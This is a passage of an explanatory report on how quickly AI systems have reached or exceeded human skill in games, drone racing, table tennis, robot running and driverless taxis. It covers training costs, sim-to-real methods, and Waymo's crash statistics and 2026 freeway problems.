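| Extra inputs specific to Go | 1.55 times |
| Varying the amount of search | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing the bad ones from π | 1.25 times |

These factors multiply to about 9. Wu thinks this is an underestimate, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended, and attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in software and hardware. The techniques that rely on knowledge of Go account for a factor of about 2.6, so a fully general method would have been noticeably slower.

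The savings may be smaller in other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that the best way to divide computing power between more games and deeper searches depends on the game. By 2022, training KataGo's newest networks had taken over 15,000 GPU-days (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*), about 29 times as many as the original run.

### How the cost grows with the game

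In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how training depends on the size of the problem. He used Hex, a game where two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. The board can be any size, and a larger one makes the game harder without changing the rules. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using about 500 GPU-hours in total.

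Once a program had started to improve, training it with ten times the computing power added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the games. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven. On the 9×9 board, the fastest program came close to perfect play in about three hours on one GPU.

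If the trend continued, an 11×11 board would take 49 times as long, or about six days on the same GPU, and a 13×13 board about 300 days. Jones did not test this, because the program he used as a standard of perfect play played perfectly only on boards up to 9×9. But the figures suggest that training time depends strongly on the size of the game.

Progress was smooth at every board size, with no jump that would suggest a sudden insight. A program can still go from novice to champion in one afternoon, because each multiplication of computing power by the same factor adds the same number of points. Between its 33rd second and its ninth hour, a nine-hour run multiplies the computing power it has used by a thousand, which would add 1,500 points at Jones's rate. The computers behind chess programs grew more powerful by about 38% a year, so a thousandfold increase took them 21 years. The comparison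 is loose, because Hex is not chess and those programs used their computing power during play rather than training, but the faster increase in computing power accounts for much of the difference in time.

Jones also found that a program given ten times more training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for Connect Four and the board game Pentago, where strength also rose predictably with network size.

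### Games that needed more than self-play

In Go, a program that beats its previous version is usually better against other opponents as well. But in rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock learns to beat itself with paper, then scissors, then rock again, so it beats each previous version without ever improving. The video game StarCraft II has similar cycles, because a plan that defeats an early attack may lose to an opponent who ignores defence and builds up an economy.

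AlphaStar's developers therefore trained it in a league of different opponents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes this league as a mixture of main players and two kinds of exploiters. Main exploiters train to beat the current main players, while league exploiters look for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The main players then have to learn to defend against whatever the exploiters find. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaStar also started from recordings of human games. It reached Grandmaster, the top division of the game's public ranking, which is a lower standard than beating the best human.

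Dota 2, a video game between teams of five, took OpenAI much longer than a few days. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019 and then beat the world champions in a best-of-three match. The training itself took 180 days, spread over ten months because the team sometimes restarted it or went back to an earlier version. It used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computation, more than 600,000 times the limit for Jones's largest Hex runs. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. The program learned without human games, playing partly against its own past versions, but its designers wrote extra rewards for progress during the game.

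Poker poses a different problem because players cannot see each other's cards. A chess position has the same value however the players reached it, but the value of a poker bet depends on how often the player would make the same bet with a weak hand. A player who never bluffs will win little with strong hands, because opponents will fold. Good play therefore requires mixing actions in the right proportions, and AlphaZero's search cannot work out those proportions.

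Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, instead used counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself and, for each action in each situation, keeps a total of how much more that action would have earned than the program's actual policy. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. If folding has a total of −5, calling 10 and raising 30, the program never folds, calls 25% of the time and raises 75%. The policy may keep shifting from round to round, but in a two-player game its average over all rounds approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run.

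Dharna and colleagues note that Libratus made unusually large bets that top players did not use at the time. In 2019 its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables, where the guarantee for two players does not hold.

### What a small team could do by 2026

Later work casts doubt on whether all this machinery was needed. Straka and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which simple, carefully tuned reinforcement learning matched or beat more specialised methods on standard games with hidden information. They also cite a superhuman program for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, that used a single learner and no league.

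Their own test was Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's general. Players see only the area around their own territory. The program trained for seven days on four GPUs, using no human games and playing only against its current self. Its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

Plain self-play needed some help because, at the normal starting distance of at least 17 steps, an untrained program almost never found the enemy general and so had hardly any wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore placed the generals two to six steps apart at first and increased the distance in five stages.

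Much of the speed came from engineering. The researchers rewrote the simulator to run on a GPU, where it processed over 40 million game turns a second, compared with about 8,800 for the previous simulator on a 64-thread computer. They also skipped the least useful three-quarters of the data, mostly from positions where the outcome was already clear, which halved the time for each round of training. For public play, they used a running average of the network's weights over about the last thousand rounds. This made the program stronger, perhaps because the average retained defences against playing styles that the latest version no longer faced.

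The program then competed in the game's public ranking for two months. It finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It won 70% of its games against the highest-rated humans. It also beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The program can run on a laptop. The game allows every player one move per half-second, so the program could not win by acting more often than its opponents.

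This is superhuman play, in the sense of beating the best human on average, after 28 GPU-days of training. KataGo's main run used 513 GPU-days, but the games differ and the GPUs may not be equally fast. The best human at Generals.io is also a weaker standard than the best at Go or chess, because Generals.io has only several thousand active players. Development took longer than the week of training. An earlier program by two of the same researchers, which relied on human games, extra rewards and a population of opponents, had only reached the top 25 in 2025.

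## Do robots acquire physical skills as quickly?

Training a robot to beat skilled people can take less than an hour in a simulator, but building a good enough robot and simulator has taken years. A chess simulator follows the same rules as the real game, so a policy that wins in training also wins outside it, but any simulation of flight or a bouncing ball is slightly wrong. Training on a real drone is slow, because it can't fly faster than real time and may break in a crash. Most robots that have beaten skilled people therefore rely on **sim-to-real transfer**, training a policy in a simulator and then using it in the physical world.

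### How a policy moves from a simulator to a machine

A flight simulator computes a drone's next state from its current one:

s′ = f(s, a; θ),

where s is the drone's position, speed and orientation, a is the command to the motors, and θ is a list of physical constants such as drag and thrust. The policy practises in this simulator by reinforcement learning. Engineers then copy it to the machine, usually without further training.

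Small errors in θ matter at racing speed. Suppose a drone's real thrust is 10% lower than in the simulator, so that it accelerates at 27 metres per second squared instead of the simulated 30. After half a second without a correction, the drone is ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 0.375 metres from where it should be. For a gate 1.5 metres wide, that is half the distance from the centre to the edge.

Engineers have two main remedies. One is **domain randomisation**, which varies the constants at random between practice flights. If the drag is estimated at 1.0 and varied by up to 30%, the policy has to fly well with any drag between 0.7 and 1.3, a range that probably includes the true value. However, a policy trained for many possible drones flies more cautiously than one trained for a single drone.

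The other remedy is to measure the simulator's errors. Engineers fly the real machine, record how its movements differ from the prediction, and add the difference to the simulator:

s′ = f(s, a; θ) + e(s, a).

This gives a more accurate simulator, but only for the situations that the test flights covered.

### Swift

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, relied on measured errors. Their drone, Swift, was the first to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races. Pilots in this sport steer a drone through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera.

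Swift's policy gained points for getting closer to the next gate, keeping that gate in the camera's view and giving smooth commands. It lost five points for a crash, which also ended the practice flight. One hundred simulated drones practised at once on a single desktop computer, taking a combined 100 million steps in 50 minutes.

Kaufmann and colleagues then flew the real drone around the track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras recorded its true position. The recordings showed that the real drone accelerated differently from the simulated one and misjudged its own position because fast flight blurs the camera image. The improved simulator corrected the acceleration at each moment by the average error from the five most similar moments in the recordings. The policy practised for another 20 million steps with corrections for both errors, which would take ten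 minutes at the earlier training speed. A second round of real flights and retraining made almost no difference.

The human pilots had a week to practise on the same track. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. All three were champions, and Vanover and Bitmatta had won international titles. Swift's fastest time was half a second faster than the best human time.

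Fifteen wins in 25 races is only weak evidence that Swift was better than the champions, because a drone with an even chance in each race would win at least 15 about one time in five. Swift was faster on average in time trials, but eight of its ten losses came from collisions, four with the other drone and four with a gate. A pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, but Swift had no information about its opponent, so it flew just as hard when it was ahead.

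Some of Swift's speed came from its sensors. It needed 40 milliseconds to respond to what it sensed, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot. It left the starting podium 120 milliseconds earlier on average, which is about a quarter of its half-second lead. It could also measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. But its camera was slower, taking 30 images a second to the pilots' 120.

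Swift depended on familiar conditions. A change in lighting could make the gates hard to detect, and Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash. Its makers also needed the external cameras to collect the correction data, so they could not easily have prepared it for a track that someone else controlled.

### Racing outside the laboratory

The organisers of an April 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi removed that help. Each drone carried one camera and a sensor for acceleration and rotation, and teams could not use external cameras or measure the track precisely. A team from Delft University of Technology won the knockout tournament against human pilots, beating three world champions in a row. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) describes this as the first time an autonomous drone beat human champions in an international competition.

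*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes the Delft system. Its policy was a tiny neural network, with three layers of 64 units, that sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The team mostly used domain randomisation, and for most of their policies they varied nearly every physical constant by 40% or 50%. They still needed some measurements to choose the values they varied around. To find out how the drone's weight distribution affected its rotation, for instance, they took off the propellers and threw it spinning through the air.

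Kaufmann and colleagues had found that a policy trained with randomisation could not complete a single lap in simulation once they added realistic sensor errors or aerodynamics. They acknowledge that comparing it with Swift was somewhat unfair, because only Swift had real flight data to learn from. Delft's win suggests that randomisation can work if the ranges are wide and the rest of the system estimates the drone's position well. The two teams used different drones and tracks, so their results do not show which remedy is better in general.

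The Delft team trained several policies during the competition and could choose between speed and safety. The most cautious one took about 23 seconds for two laps and completed 88% of its 43 flights. A faster one took about 17 seconds and completed five of its seven flights. Average times in simulation closely matched the real ones, but crash rates did not, because the simulator left out errors in the drone's vision.

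Several of the real problems came from the hardware:

- Hard turns and vibration exceeded the 16 g that the acceleration sensor could measure, and the drone lost track of its position. Two of four flights crashed. The team programmed the drone to use its own model of flight whenever the sensor's readings became implausible, and the next three flights succeeded.
- A camera cable rubbed against other parts and spoiled between 8% and 75% of the images in ten flights. The drone could complete the course with half of its images damaged, but crashed when three-quarters were.
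- The flexible camera mount shifted after crashes and repairs. The team flew a safe policy around the track, compared where the gates appeared with where they should have been, and recalculated the camera's angle.

The Delft drone finished its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, and no human pilot in the tournament finished in less than 19.14. The organisers' results give no finishing times for the three champions against the Delft drone, or for either drone in the final. The win therefore shows that the drone was fast and survived three heats, but three is a small sample. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, it flew into another team's drone because it could not detect other drones.

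*An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) fairly contrasts the win with Swift's races, which took place in a laboratory. But a human champion won the next edition in January 2026, when Minchan Kim of South Korea beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) by five heats to four. According to *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), Kim often let the drone lead in the early heats, flew carefully and waited for it to crash. The drone hit a gate in the deciding heat and could not continue.

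The TII drone was the fastest autonomous entry, with a lap of 12.032 seconds to the Delft team's 12.832, according to Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII team, told Dajani that the difference was that Kim could get back into a race after a fall and the drone could not. Unfamiliar lighting affected its camera, and the air from a nearby drone disturbed its sensors. The team had trained with simulated disturbances, but some problems appeared only in real races.

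By these results, the drones are superhuman in speed over a clear lap, but about level with the best pilots in races.

### Ace, the table tennis robot

Table tennis is harder to simulate, because the ball's path depends on its spin and on how it meets the racket. Engineers built the first table tennis robots in 1983, and for decades later robots mostly played amateurs, often with modified equipment that limited spin and speed. In 2020 Sony's research company, Sony AI, began work on a robot called Ace. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) describes how Ace progressed from juggling a ball to friendly rallies and then to matches. The first people to play with it wore helmets and pads.

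*Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche et al., 2026) describes the version of Ace that played in April 2025. Sony AI built its eight-jointed arm for table tennis. Nine ordinary cameras located the ball 200 times a second, and three further systems measured its spin using sensors that register only changes in the image. Ace took 20.2 milliseconds to go from sensing to movement, compared with roughly 230 for an elite player.

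The policy for rallies learned entirely in simulation. During training, a second network, the critic, estimated how well the policy was doing. The critic received the ball's exact position and spin, while the policy received only noisy measurements like those it would get in a real match. Guided by the critic, the policy learned to combine its sensor readings and anticipate the ball. The robot no longer needed the critic after training. Dürr had seen this approach work in GT Sophy, Sony's agent for a racing game, but did not expect it to work on a physical robot.

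In April 2025 Ace won three of its five matches against elite players, who had all played for over ten years and trained about 20 hours a week. It lost both of its matches against professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, although Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) reports that it won one game against a professional. In December 2025 it won one of two matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo.

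Between February and April 2026, Ace played eight professionals who had current or past world rankings, and won at least one match against seven of them. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives these results:

| Player | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace |
|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75% in February, 100% in March |
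| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% |

Only the matches against Hirano, Kihara, Ryuzaki and Igarashi had outside umpires. The others followed the official rules but were internal tests.

Sony AI made many changes in the year between the two sets of matches:

- **Larger networks.** The policy doubled in size to about 4.5 million weights, and the critic grew eightfold to about 51.5 million. One policy could now play nine kinds of shot, with three directions and three kinds of spin, where the earlier version had switched between separate networks.
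- **Match data.** Sony AI added shots from the 2025 matches and from later practice against professionals to the training. The same data improved the simulator's models of how the ball flies and how it bounces off the table and racket.
- **Anticipation.** Professionals left Ace less time to respond, so a new reward encouraged the robot to start moving towards the ball early.
- **Serves.** The simulator now varied how the robot tossed the ball, which is a form of domain randomisation. Far fewer serves then failed on the real robot, and Ace could use a greater variety in matches.
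- **Hardware.** New parts made the robot over 4 kilograms lighter, and two of its joints got stronger motors. It could accelerate faster and put more spin on the ball.
- **Lower latency.** The time needed to detect the ball fell from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds.

Sony AI says it could improve the robot mostly by retraining. That seems plausible given the list, but the motors, the simulator and the policy all changed between the two sets of matches, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

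The simulator was least accurate on the hardest shots. As the opponents got stronger and the smashes faster, the team discovered that it had overestimated air resistance at high speed, so the simulated ball landed on the table when the real one flew past the end. This error was hard to notice earlier because weaker players do not hit the ball that hard. Better sensors gave the team cleaner data for the simulator, the improved simulator produced a stronger robot, and that robot could then collect data from faster rallies. Each round of improvement required matches against real people, which take place at human speed.

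Ace plays at a professional level but is not yet superhuman. It won fewer than half of its matches against two of the four men, and half against a third. Miu Hirano, who won Olympic silver in the women's team event in 2021 and 2024, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men. She found that it made no mistakes in steady rallies, but expected men with better serves or more power to break through its defence. This is only one player's opinion, but it fits the results.

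One reason may be that Ace cannot match the professionals' most extreme spin, although Sony AI's measurements show that it now hits the ball about as fast as they do. It also tends to hit the ball early after the bounce, even when a human would step back, which may limit its range of shots. These players were also facing Ace for the first time. Hirano said that she normally looks for an opponent's weaknesses by judging what they expect or how confident they feel, and could not do this with a robot. Ranked players who had months to study Ace might find weaknesses that they would miss in a first match.

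### Running

Humanoid robots improved even faster at running. In April 2025, only six teams finished Beijing's first half-marathon for robots. All took more than two and a half hours, and operators had to guide the machines throughout. *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (Yan, 2026) reports that a year later Flash, a robot made by the phone company Honor, finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds while navigating autonomously. The human record at the time was 57 minutes and 20 seconds.

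Shorter races followed the same pattern at the World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August of both years. The times below come from *机器人中短跑成绩一年内全面超越人类，背后发生了什么？* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a *Beijing News* article on how robots overtook human runners within a year, and the Associated Press's *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026).

| Distance | Winning robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Human record |
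|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.86 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 metres | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 |
| Half-marathon | Over 2.5 hours | 50:26 | 57:20 |

Robots broke the 100-metre record several times within days. Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, ran it in 9.39 seconds at the opening ceremony on 22 August and in 9.32 seconds in the later heats. On 25 August a robot ran it in 8.86 seconds.

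These robots' running times are superhuman, but they depend on the power of the machine as well as its skill. The engineers who spoke to Sun and colleagues attributed much of the speed to hardware. Han Gang, who works on motion control for Tiangong Ultra, said that its joints have enough torque for a small electric car and that its battery can supply the power for a sprint. Guo Yijie, who led the robot's development, described large increases in the torque and speed of the joints and more reliable power electronics.

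Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 21.50 seconds in 2025 and ran it 2.3 times as fast in 2026. If a robot uses the same energy per metre at any speed, the power it needs rises in proportion to its speed, so Tiangong Ultra needed roughly 2.3 times the power. Better control alone could have produced that improvement only if the robot had used less than half of its available power in 2025.

Heat is another limit, especially over longer distances. Some half-marathon teams added liquid cooling, which lowered the temperature of the main joints from 70–80 °C to about 60 °C. Teams could also replace batteries during the race, which has no equivalent for a human runner, and they cut the time for a swap to under ten seconds.

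Navigation improved too. In 2025 Tiangong Ultra used its camera to follow the painted lines on the track. By 2026 it located itself on a map, so it could stay in its lane at full speed without seeing the lines. Nearly 40% of the robots in the 2026 half-marathon could run without remote control, and the organisers multiplied the times of the remote-controlled ones by 1.2 for the ranking.

Learning also played a part. Guo credited better learning algorithms and training methods, and the team tuned the robot separately for acceleration in the 100 metres and for bends in the longer races. A stronger motor makes a two-legged machine harder to balance. Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that balance, control and impacts all become much more difficult as speed increases. None of the engineers quantifies how much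 each cause contributed. Most likely, motors, power and cooling raised the possible speed, and learned control let the robots approach it without falling.

The robot that ran in 8.86 seconds was less successful at stopping. It hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell over, with sparks coming from its waist. Hong thought the harder questions were whether robots could stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

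### Learning without a simulator

Good simulators are hard to build for some tasks, such as folding cloth or pouring liquids, so researchers train on the robot itself. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, trained robot arms on eight such tasks, including folding boxes and putting oranges into a juicer. The robots first learned to imitate people who operated the arms remotely. The better of two imitation methods succeeded in 68% of trials on average. The robots then practised, and for most tasks a person pressed a key to reward each success. Reinforcement learning on recordings of this practice raised the average to 92%, and a short final stage of live training raised it to 100%, with 1,000 successes in 1,000 test trials.

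On several tasks the robots were as fast as expert operators or faster. This is a weak standard, because operating an arm remotely involves delays and encourages slow, careful movements. A person folding a box by hand would be a tougher comparison. Performance also fell to about 90% when the researchers changed the objects or surroundings without retraining the robots. Because practice runs in real time and someone has to supervise it and reset the objects, Lei and colleagues did most of the training on recordings and kept live practice short. Starting from human demonstrations further reduced the practice needed, whereas AlphaZero could start with millions of random games.

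### Short training, long development

Once a simulator exists, training a robot can take about as little time as training a program to play a board game. Swift trained in 50 minutes on one desktop computer, and the Delft team could train new policies during a competition. Development took much longer. At the first autonomous drone races, in 2016, the top speed was 0.6 metres a second. By 2019 it had reached 2.5 metres a second in the same series. Drones reached 9.2 that year in another contest, which had better-funded teams and standard hardware, but the two best still took almost twice as long as a professional pilot. Swift beat champions in 2022 at speeds of up to 22 metres a second, and the Delft drone reached 28 in 2025. Delft used a type of network that a European Space Agency laboratory had first developed for landing spacecraft.

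Racing drones took about six years to go from very slow flight to champion level, but only the last three of those to get there from half the speed of a professional. Ace took five years to beat elite players and one more to beat ranked professionals. Running robots went from less than half the speed of the fastest humans to faster than them within about a year of their first public competitions. Progress in Go was similar, with programs taking decades to reach strong amateur level and AlphaGo going the rest of the way in two years.

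The last stage can be quick because most of the slow work is finished by then. Sony AI already had an arm, cameras and a simulator in 2025, and could improve each with data from matches. Money and competition probably also helped. The half-marathon grew from about two dozen teams to over 100 in a year, and the Robot Games had 138% more teams than the year before, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026).

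Drone racing shows that robots are not guaranteed to acquire physical skills as quickly. More than three years after Swift first beat human champions, a human still won the Abu Dhabi final, although the autonomous drones there were limited to one camera and no external help. *On Your Own* (2025), a study by TII researchers, lists reliable position estimates at extreme speed, safe racing between humans and robots, and sim-to-real transfer among the open problems.

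## How long has driving taken, and how good is it now?

Driving has taken much longer than drone racing or table tennis. Teams first raced driverless vehicles for a large public prize in 2004. Twenty years later, driverless taxis from the American company Waymo were crashing less often than the average human driver in the cities where they carried passengers. That result applies only to city streets. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept driving into roadworks.

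### From desert races to paid rides

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held its first race for driverless vehicles in March 2004, on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best one got stuck after about seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock town on a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic laws and drive among other moving cars. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's team won.

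Google hired engineers from these teams and in 2009 started its own project, which later became Waymo. In 2015 a blind man rode alone in one of its cars through Austin, Texas, the first such ride on public roads. In 2017 Waymo began testing cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, and in 2020 it opened driverless rides to the public there, 11 years after the project started.

Most of Waymo's early autonomous miles were driven with a person ready to take over. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one year to drive the next 10 million, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Truly driverless miles came later. Waymo had driven 1 million of them by early 2023, about 127 million by September 2025 and 271 million by June 2026, so more than half came in the nine months to June 2026. Much of this growth came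 from adding cars and cities, so it doesn't measure skill. Waymo had driverless service in 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. That works out to about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and about 180 injury crashes where they would have had over 1,000. The counts include every crash in which a moving Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

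Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Finally, it raises the human rate for injury crashes, because the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that about 32% of them are never reported to police. Without this last step, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 95% figure for serious injuries includes no such correction.

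Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Waymo knows only its own side of most crashes, so the per-driver rate is the fair comparison. Comparing Waymo with the combined rate would make it look almost twice as bad, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

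Empty Waymo cars, which have no one inside to hurt, explain little of the company's lower injury rate. Crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent, and airbags open whether or not anyone is sitting behind them. Newer cars also explain little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo carried out with the reinsurance company Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

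The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. Companies like Waymo must report even the lightest contact, which human drivers rarely do, so IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. It found that Waymo had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

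The two comparisons agree less closely for individual cities. The IIHS figures in the last column cover all police-reportable crashes, while the other columns cover only injury crashes.

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction, by Waymo's count | Reduction, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
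| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | Slightly more crashes |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | Not studied |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 68% |

Waymo's own injury rate is similar across cities, but the human benchmark in San Francisco is more than three times the one in Phoenix. The size of the reduction in each city therefore depends mostly on the human benchmark. San Francisco has the largest reduction by Waymo's method and the smallest in the IIHS study. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low IIHS figure may come from inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. Waymo's weighting towards dense districts may also raise its San Francisco benchmark. IIHS had very little data for Austin because Waymo was still testing there. The overall advantage seems real, because it appears under two different methods, but the figure for any one city is much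 less certain.

Critics have asked for more evaluations that do not rely on Waymo. According to Quartz, their other main points are that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, and that severe crashes are rare, so there are few to count. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more at night.

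### Better than the average driver

The average in these comparisons includes drivers who are drunk, half asleep or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA considers this far too low a bar. If such drivers covered 5% of all miles and crashed ten times as often per mile as everyone else, the average crash rate would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times that of attentive drivers. A car with 82% fewer crashes than average would then crash about a quarter as often as attentive drivers. The 5% and the tenfold crash rate are invented, but the result suggests that Waymo is probably better than a typical attentive driver on the same streets.

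No one has directly measured how often attentive drivers crash per mile, because nobody records how many miles people drive while attentive. Waymo compares its software in simulated near-collisions with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the hazard, but it cannot turn that model into a crash rate per mile. There is also no public data for taxi drivers, who would be the natural professional standard.

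The best drivers are even harder to measure. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles. At the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, that person would be in 2.3 on average, but about one in ten such drivers would be in none by chance alone. A perfect lifetime record is therefore weak evidence that a driver is exceptional, and crash records can't identify the best drivers the way Elo ratings identify the best chess players. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles, the average over the same distance would be 0.4 injury crashes, and some careful people may well do better than that.

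The comparison also doesn't measure the skill of the software alone, because Waymo's cars can request information from remote staff in unusual situations. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes this as highly automated driving but not autonomous driving (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*).

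### How many miles does it take to show that deaths are rarer?

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety. If a car causes deaths at a rate of r per mile, the probability of no deaths in n miles is

P = e^(−rn).

Suppose that a fleet has driven n miles without a death. The highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one at which this record would have had only a 5% chance. Setting P to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

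upper bound on r ≈ 3/n.

Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles with no deaths (3 / (1.09 per 100 million)). Kalra and Paddock pointed out that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Waymo's 271 million miles come very close to this number, but only a fleet without any deaths can use it. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It includes them among the roughly three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so there should be at most three, unless some are among the cases for which Waymo could not get a police report. Each fatal crash raises the upper bound:

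| Fatal crashes so far | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Miles needed to get below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Even in the best case, Waymo has not driven quite enough miles to support a conclusion about deaths, and the company acknowledges that it needs more. The comparison is also rough, because 1.09 is a national rate that includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths instead of crashes. Waymo has also simulated the fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces the crashes.

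The same method gives a much clearer result for serious injuries, because human drivers cause them often enough to allow a comparison. With three crashes observed, the upper bound on the expected number is 7.75. The benchmark is 58, so if that is right, the reduction is probably at least 87%.

Measuring the death rate precisely would take far longer than showing that it is below average. To estimate it to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate. Waymo averaged about 16 million miles a month between September 2025 and June 2026. At that pace it would take 46 years, though a growing fleet would need less time. In Go, 100 games were enough to show that AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the previous version, because every game has a winner.

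The software also changes in the meantime. Reimer argues that this makes firm conclusions difficult, since the current version may be quite different from the versions that drove many of the recorded miles. The criticism is fair, but it would be more serious if the miles were spread evenly over many years. Waymo pools all its versions because splitting the data would leave too few crashes to compare.

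### The freeway ban and the recalls of November 2026

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. NHTSA counted 13 cases of Waymo cars driving into roadworks in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, recalled thousands of cars in June for a software change, and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

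The change did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of US Route 101 south of San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to use the shoulder to pass police cars that were driving slowly across the freeway to hold back traffic.

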